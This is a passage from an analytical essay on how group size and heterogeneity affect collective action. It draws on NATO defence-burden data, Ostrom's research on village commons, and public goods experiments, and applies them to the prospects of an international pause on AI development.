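Everything so far assumes that contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer questioned that assumption in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), which compared three rules for how individual contributions determine what the group gets. Suppose three members provide 2, 5 and 9 units. Under the summation rule, the group has 16. Under the best-shot rule it has 9, because only the largest contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule it has 2, because only the smallest does. Donations to a charity follow the summation rule. The search for a vaccine is close to a best shot, since the world needs only one that works. A quarantine is close to a weakest link, since an infection that escapes from one country can reach all the others.

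For a best-shot good, a large group has an advantage that Olson's argument leaves out. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being able to make the discovery, the chance that at least one of them can is 19% with two members, 41% with five and 65% with ten. Everyone except the member who succeeds can free-ride without affecting the result. The main danger is that members duplicate the work or all wait for somebody else to do it.

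A member gains nothing by free riding on a weakest-link good, because doing less than the others lowers the level for itself too. Suppose each member gains 5 from every unit of the common level, and its first unit costs 1, its second 2 and so on. If the others provide five units, a member that stops at four saves 5 and loses 5, and one that stops at three saves 9 and loses 10. Five is also the best level for the group, so identical members can reach the ideal outcome without coercion, however many there are. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods, and their laboratory subjects behaved as predicted.

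A low level of provision, however, is as stable as a high one, because a member gains nothing by providing more than two units if the others provide only two. To reach the high level, each member has to expect the others to provide it too, and that expectation is harder to sustain when members can't see each other's costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, model members who know only their own costs and find that several outcomes remain stable and that even the best of them is inefficient.

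The other catch is that real members are not identical. A poor country may be unable to afford the quarantine its rich neighbours want it to have. The rich countries then face an ordinary free-rider problem over who pays for it. Each added member is another that might not keep up, so enlarging the group can still do harm.

### When Olson's claim holds

The part of Olson's claim that has held up best over fifty years of argument is that the gap between what a group provides and what would be best for it widens as the group grows. This is true of most goods whose supply is the sum of members' contributions, including goods in joint supply, but not of weakest-link goods among identical members. The stronger claims, that larger groups provide less in total or nothing at all, generally require that members compete for the benefit, so that each newcomer leaves less for the rest.

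Small groups also fare better if members act independently and taking part requires time or money. Suppose a project needs thirty participants from a group of a hundred, and each must spend time and money before knowing whether enough others will turn up. Members may hold back, either hoping that thirty others will take part or fearing that only twenty will. Battaglini and Palfrey (2023), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study the best arrangement a group could design when its members' preferences are private and the arrangement must give them reason to report those preferences honestly and do what it asks. As the group becomes very large, its chance of success tends to the same limit as that of an unorganised group. Where that limit is zero, though, the organised group approaches it much more slowly, so even a very large one can keep a substantial chance of success.

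Olson's prediction about who bears the burden is less secure. He was thinking of groups that have to provide something, but some groups need their members to refrain from something. For example, two fleets might fish the same waters, one with two boats and the other with eight. Each boat at sea earns its owner 10 but thins the stock of fish, which costs each fleet 6. An owner therefore gains 4 from each boat it sends out, so all ten boats sail. The small fleet earns 20 and loses 60, while the large fleet earns 80 and loses 60. Both would have broken even by staying in port, so only the small fleet is worse off at sea. In this case the large fleet exploits the small one, and the member with the largest capacity has no reason to agree to a ban unless the others pay it to.

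## NATO's defence burden and its dominant member

A defence alliance depends on its members' contributions, mostly troops and weapons, so it is a natural test of Olson's prediction that the largest member pays for the rest. The United States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO in 1949, and the United States has always been its dominant member. It has the most capacity and also benefits most, since it has the most to defend. It would have paid for a great deal of defence on its own, which makes NATO a privileged group in Olson's sense.

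By the 1960s many Americans thought their country was paying too much for NATO's defence. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) pointed out in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that one might have expected the Europeans to pay more, because they were nearer the front line and less able to defend themselves alone. They thought national interest could explain the difference, which some people put down to American moral superiority.

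### How each ally reacts to the others

Forces that deter an attack on one ally also deter attacks on the others, and a new ally usually takes little protection away from existing members. Olson and Zeckhauser therefore treat deterrence as a collective good, and they work out the consequences for two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In an example with invented numbers, Big Atlantis has an income of 150 and Little Atlantis has 120. Each buys defence until the money it has left equals the amount of defence it enjoys. Alone, each would spend half its income, or 75 for Big Atlantis and 60 for Little Atlantis.

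Now they form an alliance. Little Atlantis benefits from Big Atlantis's 75 for free, so it cuts its own spending from 60 to 22.5. Big Atlantis can count on that 22.5 and cuts its spending to about 64, so Little Atlantis goes back up to about 28. The adjustments shrink until Big Atlantis spends 60 and Little Atlantis spends 30, at which point neither wants to change. Big Atlantis is spending 40% of its income on defence and Little Atlantis 25%, although they would have spent the same proportion alone. If Big Atlantis had an income of 240, twice its ally's, it would spend 120 and Little Atlantis would spend nothing.

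The two countries also buy too little in total, as Olson's algebra predicts, because neither counts what another unit is worth to its ally. Together they buy 90 units, but 135 would be best for the alliance.

The one exception to the lopsided burden is a country in extreme danger. When an ally spends more, such a country may put everything it saves back into defence instead of cutting its own spending. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort from 1941 to 1944 while American mobilisation added more and more strength to its side.

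Olson had already argued that a large member's threat to contribute less is hard to believe. In an alliance, carrying out the threat could also do irreversible harm, since a country that disarms to press its allies to contribute more may lose its independence before they do. Expelling a small ally could also backfire, because the enemy may take it over and grow stronger. Once the large powers have signed a treaty promising to defend the small ones, they have given up their best bargaining tool.

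### The test on 1964 budgets

If the model is right, allies with larger economies should spend a larger percentage of their income on defence. Olson and Zeckhauser ranked fourteen NATO members by gross national product (GNP, a country's total income) and by defence budget as a percentage of GNP. They left out Iceland, which has no army.

| Country | GNP in 1964, $ billion | Defence, % of GNP | Rank by defence % |
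| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 569.0 | 9.0 | 1 |
| Germany | 88.9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 79.5 | 7.0 | 3 |
| France | 73.4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Italy | 43.6 | 4.1 | 10 |
| Canada | 38.1 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Netherlands | 15.0 | 4.9 | 7 |
| Belgium | 13.4 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Denmark | 7.7 | 3.3 | 13 |
| Turkey | 6.7 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Norway | 5.6 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Greece | 4.3 | 4.2 | 9 |
| Portugal | 2.9 | 7.7 | 2 |
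| Luxembourg | 0.5 | 1.7 | 14 |

The Spearman rank correlation between the rankings was 0.49, which is significant at the 5% level, and 0.635 on separate figures for 1960. This measure is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Income per head doesn't explain the result, because it had no significant relationship with the percentage spent on defence.

With only fourteen countries, removing one can change the correlation a lot. Without the United States, the correlation for 1964 falls to 0.36, which is too low to be statistically significant. It rises to 0.73 without Portugal, which was fighting an independence movement in Angola and so used much of its army for a purpose its allies didn't share. The United States had 60% of the fourteen countries' combined GNP but accounted for 71% of their combined defence spending.

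NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots, provided another test. Each ally paid a negotiated percentage of the cost of any addition, so a small ally that wanted another pipeline paid for only part of it. In 1960 the United States accounted for 63% of the allies' combined national income and 74% of their military budgets, but it paid only 37% of infrastructure costs. The smaller allies tended to pay a larger fraction of their income towards infrastructure than the larger ones. This fits Olson's rule about dividing the cost of each additional unit. However, the facilities were all in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, so those countries had private reasons to pay.

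### Spending that benefits only the country that pays

The correlation between a member's size and its defence burden faded after the mid-1960s. The economists Todd Sandler and John Forbes proposed an explanation in 1980, which Sandler developed with other co-authors over the following decades. They argued that defence spending yields joint products, meaning that the same spending produces some benefits for the whole alliance and others only for the country that pays.

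Suppose a warship costs 10 and is worth 4 to a small ally because it strengthens the alliance, so the ally won't buy it. If the ship would also patrol the ally's fishing grounds, a benefit worth another 8, it is worth 12 in total and the ally will buy it. Another American warship would be no substitute, because it would add to deterrence but wouldn't patrol the fishing grounds. The larger the part of the benefit that goes only to the ally, the less the ally cuts its spending when others spend more, and the closer its share of the cost comes to its share of the benefit.

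NATO's strategy also changed. In the 1950s and early 1960s it relied heavily on the threat of American nuclear retaliation, which could cover an additional ally at little extra cost. In 1967 the alliance adopted a doctrine called flexible response, under which it would first meet a conventional attack with conventional forces. Troops guarding one stretch of border cannot guard another at the same time, so each ally had more reason to maintain its own troops.

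Olson and Zeckhauser had noticed the private benefits and concluded that allies who distrust one another may keep larger forces, which makes the alliance stronger. Greece and Turkey have long armed partly against each other. In 2017–2021 they spent a larger share of gross domestic product (GDP) on defence than any other NATO member except the United States, according to figures in *You don't Pay Your Bills You Get No Protection* (Founta, Kollias and Tzeremes, 2025). Greece spent 3%, while Germany, the largest European economy, spent 1.3%.

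Free riding has not disappeared. Kuokštytė and Kuokštis (2024), in *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending*, estimated how 27 allies responded to one another's budgets up to 2021. When all the other allies permanently raise their spending by 1%, the average ally cuts its own by about 0.02% at first and by 0.21–0.31% in total over fifteen years. The result holds when the United States is excluded. These cuts are far smaller than they would be if defence were a purely collective good. One per cent of the other allies' current spending is roughly $15 billion, more than the entire defence budget of many members, and in the Atlantis example a gift of that size would lead a small country to stop spending altogether.

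Free riding also varies with the type of spending. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found the most free riding in equipment spending and less in personnel spending. Joint products may partly explain this, since a government that pays soldiers also supports jobs at home.

### The rise in European spending

In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, NATO leaders pledged to spend 2% of GDP on defence. At The Hague in 2025, they raised the target to 5% by 2035. At least 3.5% of GDP must go to core defence, and up to 1.5% can go to broader items like protecting infrastructure and computer networks (NATO 2026). The allies will review the plan in 2029. European members and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence in 2014 and 2.3% in 2025, when their spending rose by nearly 20%.

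NATO estimated in July 2026 that its members other than the United States would spend $634 billion on defence that year, up 11% from 2025, while the United States would spend $850 billion (both in 2021 prices). *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian think tank ICDS, calculates that these members' share of the alliance's spending has risen from 30.3% in 2021 to 42.7%. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Greece will each spend more than 3.5% of GDP, a larger percentage than the United States. Norway has overtaken the United States in spending per head, according to the Atlantic Council's *NATO defense spending tracker* (2025).

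The ranking that Olson and Zeckhauser found therefore no longer holds at the top, where small countries now spend the highest percentages of GDP. The American excess has shrunk less than these figures suggest. The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025* reports that the United States had 52% of the allies' GDP and 60% of their defence spending that year. Its share of spending was about 15% larger than its share of income, compared with 18% in 1964.

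### American pressure or fear of Russia

American presidents have complained about European free riding since Eisenhower. Olson and Zeckhauser expected appeals to fairness to fail because it was in the smaller allies' interest to contribute little. In *Transatlantic Shakedown*, Becker, Kreps and colleagues (2024) compared presidents' statements with allies' later spending and concluded that public criticism was at best ineffective and might reduce contributions in the long run.

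Founta and her co-authors are more favourable to Donald Trump, who told allies in 2018 to raise spending by January 2019 or the United States would go it alone. They found a break in the trend of defence spending in 2018 or 2019 in 21 countries and call this tentative evidence of a Trump effect, though they say it does not prove causation. The evidence is weak because spending had been rising since 2014, and the method finds as many as four breaks in some countries' thirteen annual figures. The 21 countries also include Sweden, which did not join NATO until 2024.

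Pledges seem to work better than scolding. *The Time for Europe to Step Up Is Now* (Becker, Lute and Webster, 2024) compares the Nordic countries after the 2014 pledge. Denmark and Norway, which had signed it, raised spending faster and further than Finland and Sweden, which were then outside NATO and faced at least as much danger from Russia. The comparison covers only four countries, but the 2025 figures also suggest that the pledge mattered. DW, the German broadcaster, lists ten allies that reported spending between 2.00% and 2.05% of GDP, and it seems unlikely that so many would settle on almost the same percentage without a target. Revised figures later put three of the ten, Albania, Czechia and Slovenia, below 2%.

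Fear of Russia best explains which countries go far beyond the target. Four of the five that exceed 3.5% border Russia, and the fifth, Greece, was spending heavily long before the war in Ukraine. Spain, at the other end of Europe, has rejected the 5% target. If American pressure were the main cause, spending would probably not vary so much with distance from Russia.

The jump in 2025 is harder to attribute, because American pressure and fear of Russia may work together. In the Atlantis model, an ally spends more when it expects less from its partner. A believable threat to quit the alliance lowers that expectation, whereas a complaint about unfairness doesn't change it. In his second term Trump hinted at leaving, and The Brussels Times' *NATO faces shift as US pushes for ‘fairer’ security burden sharing* (2026) reports that in August the United States was reviewing its forces in Europe. A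 Polish minister who doubts that the Americans would defend Poland has more reason to fear Russia, so American policy may have raised European spending partly by making Europe feel less safe.

### Adding effort and securing restraint

When a small ally failed to provide a brigade, the United States could raise one itself. The alliance might still have had too little defence, but it had much more than the small allies would have paid for. A government that wants an AI pause, however, cannot make up for a rival's training run by cancelling two of its own. It can restrain itself, as the United States later did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the rival's programme continues unless the rival also decides to stop.

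American defence efforts may have secured some nuclear restraint in Europe. Lanoszka argues in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that apparent European free riding grew out of a Cold War bargain in which allies agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. Britain and France built their own, but most other allies could do without them because the United States promised to defend them against a shared enemy. The United States has no similar protection to offer China in exchange for an AI pause.

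## Village forests and Ostrom's case for institutions

Villagers who share a forest have a problem more like an AI pause than NATO's is, because the forest lasts only if people take less wood than they would like. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin (not Russell Hardin) argued that users of a shared resource inevitably ruin it, since each counts his own gain from taking more and ignores the loss to the others. He saw only two remedies, state control and private ownership. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom gave evidence of a third, describing herders and farmers who had drawn up their own rules and kept to them, in some places for centuries.

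Economists call such forests and pastures common-pool resources because it is hard to keep people out of them and whatever one person takes is gone for everyone else. Because of the second feature, firewood is not a collective good, although the restraint that preserves the forest is one.

Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) accept in *Revisiting the Commons* that having more users makes it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. But Ostrom argued that the effects of group size and heterogeneity (differences among members in interests, resources or identity) vary from setting to setting, because both act through institutions, the rules a group uses to assign duties, monitor conduct and respond to violations.

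*Reformulating the Commons* (Ostrom, 2000) lists ten conditions that researchers largely agreed make self-organisation more likely. The list includes neither small group size nor similarity between users. Users are more likely to organise if, for example, they depend on the resource for their living, can easily check its condition, agree about how it works, trust one another and are free to set their own rules.

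Irrigation in Nepal provides some of the best evidence for Ostrom's view. Wai Fung Lam compared the physical condition, water supply and crop production of 150 irrigation systems, some governed by farmers and some by the state. Ostrom reports that the form of governance explained more of the variation than any other factor in his analysis, including the number of farmers. The farmers built with mud, stone and trees, while the government used concrete and steel. Yet land at the far end of the canal, where water arrives last, was in full use for 2.37 growing seasons a year in the farmers' systems and 1.82 in the government's, according to figures for 118 systems that Ostrom and colleagues reproduce. At Chiregad, the government replaced five farmer-run systems with a modern one that never reliably supplied water to more than two of the villages.

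### Who makes the rules

Ostrom recognised that making the rules is also a collective action problem. Users benefit from a good rule even if they skipped the meetings, and from a forest guard even if they didn't help to pay him. If we expect villagers to free-ride on the forest, we should also expect them to free-ride on the work of governing it.

In Ostrom's account, each user estimates D, the amount by which he would be better off under new rules, and compares it with three costs. C1 is the time and effort of agreeing on the rules, C2 is the short-term cost of changing how he uses the resource, and C3 is the long-term cost of monitoring. He gains from the change only if

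D > C1 + C2 + C3

Whether the change happens then depends on whose consent it needs. In an invented example, ten households share a forest. A limit on cutting would be worth 12 to each of seven households, while the other three, who sell firewood, would lose 2 each. The three costs of the change add up to 5 per household, so each of the seven gains 7 overall and each of the other three loses 7. If a majority can decide, the limit passes, but the three losers have a strong reason to cut wood at night, so enforcing it will cost more. If everyone must consent, the seven can still get their limit by paying the others just over 7 each, which leaves each of the seven with almost 4. But any one of the three can then hold out for more.

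### Too few to pay a guard, too many to watch

Enforcement takes money and labour, and a very small village may have too little of both. In the hills of Kumaon, in northern India, elected village councils manage forests and hire guards. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal studied 28 of these councils in 2001 and found that medium-sized groups were better than small or large ones at providing guards.

A guard's wage is much the same whether twenty or eighty households share it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that he costs 1,200 a year and is worth 30 to each household. Forty households paying for him themselves would only break even, so Russell Hardin's k is 41. A village of twenty households can't reach that number even if everyone pays. A village of four hundred could easily afford him, but it would have more trouble collecting the money, and one guard can't watch that many people.

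Yang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes*, say the Kumaon result rests on plotting monitoring against group size without accounting for other differences among villages. They accounted for such differences in their own study of the Wolong Nature Reserve in south-western China. In 2001 the reserve began paying about 1,100 households to guard parcels of forest against illegal logging. It assigned each parcel to a group of one to sixteen households, who could not choose their parcel or partners. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost the same amount of pay, unless the group had reported the culprit.

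Among 156 households in the survey, those in groups of eight or nine patrolled most, at about nine days a year each. Forest cover followed a similar curve across 151 parcels. Between 2001 and 2007, it grew most where nine households shared a parcel, by 15.8%. The paper's coefficients imply a gain of between 9% and 10% for a household guarding alone, about 13% for a group of four, and just over 10% for a group of sixteen. Very few groups were that large, so the decline beyond nine is less certain than the rise before it, although the curve remains statistically significant without the two largest groups.

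Yang and colleagues also estimated two opposing effects of group size. Each additional household raised the chance that a member would do no patrolling by 15%, but it also made the group about 10% stricter about punishing members who shirked, and a change from weak to strong enforcement cut free riding by 52%. On these figures, the stricter enforcement offsets a little over a third of the free riding that each household adds. That calculation treats both effects as constant, so it can't explain why effort peaks at eight or nine households. Yang and colleagues infer that the balance shifts as groups grow, and they expect the best size to differ elsewhere.

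Some much larger groups have also succeeded. FAO's *The twin issues of group size and homogeneity* gives the example of the Kuna people of Panama, who manage their own natural resources on a large scale and set up a protected area of 600 square kilometres in the 1980s. It attributes their success to strong leadership and shared norms, which make a large group behave more like a small one.

In 2004, Amy Poteete and Ostrom reviewed research on forests in several countries and concluded that group size has a non-linear relationship with at least some kinds of collective action. They added that size may be a result of good institutions as well as a cause of their success. A well-run forest group may attract members while a badly run one loses them, and a researcher who visits both will find the larger group doing better. Wolong avoids this problem because the reserve set the size of each group,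 but most field studies don't avoid it. As late as 2019, *Group Size and Collective Action*, by Cocciolo, Habib and Tompsett, still described the effect of size as empirically unresolved.

Medium-sized groups did better in these forests largely because they had enough money and labour to enforce the rules. The United States and China could each pay for as many inspectors as it needed, so the Kumaon result gives them little reason to bring more governments into a pause.

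### Differences in wealth, interests and identity

Many researchers favour small groups partly because their members tend to be more alike. In *The contested role of heterogeneity in collective action*, Varughese and Ostrom (2001) tested whether likeness matters by comparing 18 groups of forest users in Nepal. The groups differed in wealth inequality, in their mix of castes and ethnicities, and in how far members lived from the forest. Heterogeneity did not strongly predict how active a group was. They concluded that good rules can overcome heterogeneity, provided that the people who control the group's decisions gain enough from better rules to spend time writing them.

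With only 18 groups, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its result is good evidence that heterogeneous groups can succeed, but only weak evidence that heterogeneity does no harm.

Nagendra (2011), in *Heterogeneity and Collective Action for Forest Management*, finds that theorists generally expect economic differences to help collective action, whereas field researchers treat them as an obstacle. Olson and Russell Hardin showed that unequal interests in a good can help a group get it, and rich members often have the largest interest. But FAO cites a comparison of 23 irrigation systems in several countries, where farmers followed the rules and maintained the canals better if their incomes were similar. In dry regions of India, common land declined less in villages with smaller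 social and economic differences.

These findings are compatible if wealth helps a group provide something but makes it harder for the group to agree on restraint. A household with twenty cows on the common pasture may be willing to pay for a guard by itself to keep strangers' cattle away. But like the large fishing fleet in the earlier example, it will resist a limit such as five cows per household, which would not affect a neighbour with two cows.

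Conflicting interests are the most consistent obstacle to collective action. According to research that FAO reviews, village woodlots often failed because villagers wanted such different things from them that they could not act together. Differences in wealth seem to do much of their harm by creating such conflicts.

The case that mixed identities hinder cooperation is weaker. Ostrom and colleagues expect cultural diversity to make shared interests and understandings less likely. They describe newcomers who do not know the local rules and set off a race to use up the resource, which established users then join. But in that example, caste or language matters less than whether the newcomers accept the rules. The Nepalese groups, some of which are mixed in caste and ethnicity, show no strong effect of this diversity.

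Differences in influence can also help. In Wolong, households with strong ties to local leaders spent 54% less time on patrol than others. Yang and colleagues found no sign that officials were overlooking their absence, and concluded that these households' standing discouraged people from logging on their parcels.

Studies disagree partly because of how researchers measure success. *The Effect of Heterogeneity on Institutional Success and Conservation Outcomes*, which draws on a database of about 150 cases, points out that researchers define success in various ways and conflate different stages of collective action. A rich landowner might pay to set up a forest association and later exempt himself from its rules. His wealth would count as a help in a study of how associations begin but as a hindrance in a study of how well members obey the rules.

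### Eight principles from commons that lasted

The long-lived commons in Ostrom's book include Swiss and Japanese mountain villages and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. Their rules differed greatly in detail, so she looked for features they shared and called these design principles.

| Principle | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it |
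| Fit between benefits and costs | Rules suit local conditions, and what users receive is in proportion to what they contribute |
| Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them |
| Monitoring | Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious offences |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply |
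| Right to organise | Governments do not override the users' rules |
| Nested organisation | In large systems, small groups run local matters within larger ones |

Some of these communities solved the problem of who would do the monitoring by choosing rules that were easy to check. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a farmer could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as he could feed through the winter, a number his neighbours could easily see. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, so he had a private reason to do his job. Where Spanish farmers take water in turn, the next farmer waits at the canal and notices at once if the one before him runs over his time, so he enforces the rule for everyone by guarding his own water.

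Later research has mostly supported the principles. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found good support for them, though they suggested subdividing three of the eight. Ostrom also examined failures, such as fisheries in Turkey and irrigation projects in Sri Lanka. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* reports that the principles are usually absent where commons have failed.

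Even so, the evidence comes from a selected sample. Ostrom's team started from a bibliography that grew to nearly 5,000 cases and kept only the much smaller number in which a researcher had done long fieldwork and recorded the users, their rules and the results. Researchers can do fieldwork only where there is still something to observe, and a commons that collapsed two hundred years ago may have left no record of its rules. If nine in ten lasting commons had guards, that would be evidence for guards only if a smaller share of the vanished ones had them. The chapter on failures helps, but it covers only a handful of cases, all recent.

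A village where people trust each other may be more likely both to write good rules and to look after its forest. If so, copying the rules elsewhere would achieve less than the comparison suggests. Even if the principles do cause success, they describe what works once a group has adopted it. To judge the chances of an AI pause, someone would also need to know how often a group in trouble manages to adopt such rules, and the principles give no estimate of that.

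### From villages to states

Keohane and Ostrom (1994), in *Local Commons and Global Interdependence*, brought together research on very small and very large commons. Some villagers, like states, cannot call on a higher authority to enforce their agreements. They therefore need self-enforcing agreements, which no party gains by leaving or breaking even without such an authority. McGinnis and Ostrom (1992), in *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, argue that local and global commons problems have a fundamentally similar logical structure, so the principles behind successful cooperation should be similar too.

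However, many of the villages in this literature had support from a state. In Wolong the government paid the guards, inspected the forest twice a year and cut the pay of groups that failed. The Californian water users in Ostrom's book, who stopped the sea from ruining the groundwater under Los Angeles, reached their settlements partly through lawsuits. In *The Role of the State in Governing the Commons*, Mansbridge lists neutral information, a place to negotiate enforceable agreements, and help with monitoring and punishment among the things a state provides. She argues that new international institutions must provide them for problems such as global warming. Mansbridge (2010) notes in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons* that Ostrom herself wanted local groups to be part of larger structures that could use coercion.

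A state matters even to villagers who never see an official, because it generally stops one family from seizing another's land by force. A farmer who keeps to his quota risks losing some grass to a cheat but not his farm, so the village has time to start with small penalties and raise them. Graduated sanctions are less useful against a breakout from an AI pause, though governments could still apply them to lesser breaches, such as a late report or a refused inspection.

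Villagers can also usually see when their forest is thinning, whereas governments have no comparable measure of how close a developer is to losing control of an AI system. Ostrom thought that users were likely to organise only after they had observed substantial scarcity, and that a sudden change might overtake them before they could adapt. Villages could also learn from their mistakes, and people who ruined one pasture could sometimes move to another, but Ostrom and colleagues wrote that at the global level "there is no place to move."

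Having fewer governments helps most with getting consent. A village can often adopt a rule over some members' objections, but a treaty binds only the governments that accept it, and Ostrom and colleagues observe that this lets some governments hold out for special privileges. Each additional government whose participation is essential can demand concessions, as the firewood sellers could when the limit needed everyone's consent.

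States have nevertheless made some rules work without a world government. In Keohane and Ostrom's volume, Ronald Mitchell found that tanker crews widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching. Rules that required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water worked much better. Inspectors could see the tanks, and a ship without them had trouble getting the certificates and insurance it needed to trade. Törbel's rule about winter cows also concerned something that outsiders could easily count. But the tanker rules restrained shipping companies, which depended on ports and insurers, whereas a government running its own AI programme depends much less on anyone who could refuse it service.

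Users are also quicker to act against outsiders than to restrain themselves. A grazing association formed by eleven villages in Lesotho was quite successful at keeping other people's animals off its pasture but much less successful at making its own members follow the grazing rules. FAO treats this as a general pattern. If it holds for states, the governments with the most AI chips will find it easier to agree to keep chips from other countries than to limit how they use their own.

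## Laboratory groups of two to a hundred people

Villages and alliances differ in so many ways that the effect of their size is hard to isolate. In a laboratory, an experimenter can add people to a group while keeping the rules the same. Most experiments on group size use the public goods game, named after economists' usual term for collective goods.

### One round of the game

*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) uses a version in which each player starts a round with 50 tokens and divides them between a private account and a group account. A token in the private account earns its owner 1 cent. A token in the group account earns every member a fixed return, whoever put it there.

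With four players and a return of 0.3 cents, each player earns 50 cents if they all keep everything. If they all give everything, the group account holds 200 tokens and each earns 200 × 0.3 = 60 cents. If three give everything and the fourth keeps everything, the account holds 150 tokens, so the three givers earn 45 cents each and the free rider earns 50 + 45 = 95 cents.

A player who gives a token loses 1 cent and gets back 0.3, so keeping it pays better whatever the others do. The group gains, because each of its four members gets 0.3 cents, or 1.2 cents in total. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players whenever the return to each member is below 1 cent but the return times the number of members is above it. Groups usually play ten rounds and learn the results after each one. Purely selfish players who expected the others to be selfish too would give nothing from the start, but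 real players give a good deal at first and less as the rounds pass.

### Four people, ten people and a hundred

When a group gains a member, the others may each get less from a token, as Olson generally assumed, or the same amount, as with a good in joint supply. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated these possibilities by having groups of four and groups of ten play with both a return of 0.3 and a return of 0.75. Isaac and colleagues later added groups of 40 and 100. The table gives the average share of tokens that players contributed, as calculated by Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2015) in *Cooperation in small groups*.

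| Experiment | Return per token | 4 people | 10 people | 40 people | 100 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 13% | 29% | | |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 50% | 46% | | |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

A contributed token is worth 3 cents in total whether it returns 0.75 cents to each of four people or 0.3 cents to each of ten. When ten people divided the benefit that four had shared, which is the case Olson described, contributions fell from 50% to 29% in the first experiment and from 43% to 26% in the second. When the return per person stayed at 0.3 cents, larger groups gave more, and when it stayed at 0.75 cents, size made no clear difference. Isaac and Walker concluded that growth harms a group if it lowers each member's return, and they found no evidence that size alone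 does harm.

A hundred people would not fit in the laboratory, so in most of the later sessions students logged in over several days and played for up to three extra points on their course grade. The computer counted anyone who missed a round as giving nothing. Absences were especially common in groups of four with a return of 0.3, where they reached 60% in the later rounds, so part of the gap between small and large groups may reflect students who didn't log in. But absences can't explain the whole pattern, because contributions were even higher when Isaac and colleagues paid groups of 40 in cash for a single session.

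A return of 0.3 is very generous in a group of a hundred, because each token given is worth 30 tokens to the group. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, used returns closer to those Olson had in mind. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that 60 or 100 people could play at once, with returns of 0.02 or 0.04. At the lower return, a player who gave a round's full endowment of 120 euro cents got back 2.4 cents. In figures that Nosenzo and colleagues took from an early version of the study, groups of 60 gave an average of 11% of their endowment at a return of 0.02, and groups of 100 gave 13%. At a return of 0.04, the averages were 20% and 23%.

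Weimann and colleagues think that people contribute more when the advantage of cooperating is easier to see. They measure how visible the advantage is by how far the return exceeds the group's break-even level, which is 1/100 for a hundred people and 1/60 for sixty. The margins in the four cases are about 0.003, 0.01, 0.023 and 0.03, and contributions rise in the same order.

They conclude that Olson was wrong to expect large groups to provide almost nothing when each contribution has a negligible effect. I think the evidence supports this, but it shows large groups doing about as badly as small ones. Their groups of eight, with a return of 0.25, gave 27%. Groups of 60 and 100 achieved less than a quarter of the possible gains.

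### What changes between two people and eight

Few experiments had tested groups smaller than four, although a pause might begin with only two governments. Nosenzo and colleagues ran ten-round games with groups of two, three, four and eight students. With a return of 0.75, pairs gave 72% of their tokens on average, groups of three 55%, groups of four 65% and groups of eight 49%. All four sizes started between 71% and 77%. Pairs stayed near that level until the last round, while contributions in the other groups declined, fastest in the groups of eight. With a return of 0.3, which is too low for pairs or groups of three to gain anything by cooperating, groups of eight gave 23% and groups of four gave 11%.

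One possible reason for the faster decline is that many people cooperate only as long as everyone else does. A single free rider can then end a group's cooperation, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Each player in a pair also knows, like Hume's two neighbours, that his partner will notice if he stops giving.

The public goods game also gives large groups an advantage they may not have elsewhere. With a fixed return of 0.75, a token is worth 1.5 cents in total to a pair and 6 cents to a group of eight, so anyone who cares about the others has more reason to give in the larger group. Nosenzo and colleagues describe prisoner's dilemma experiments from the 1970s that removed this advantage by holding constant both what a cooperator lost and what the whole group gained, and larger groups cooperated less.

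Those experiments are probably the better guide to an AI pause. One government's restraint already makes the whole world safer, so adding signatories doesn't increase its value the way adding players increases the value of a contribution in the public goods game.

### Restraint in a market

Market experiments test restraint more directly, because firms that want a high price have to produce less than they would like. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two, three, four and five firms. Each player chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Pairs sometimes colluded, holding output down to keep the price up. Groups of three tended to produce the competitive amount, at which no firm gains by changing its own output. Groups of four or five never colluded, and typically produced that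 amount or more.

An invented example shows why it is harder for firms to limit their output when there are more of them. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. The firms' combined profit is highest when they produce 50 units in total.

| Profit per firm | Two firms | Four firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All hold back | 1,250 | 625 |
| One cheats while the rest hold back (the cheat's profit) | 1,406 | 977 |
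| All compete | 1,111 | 400 |

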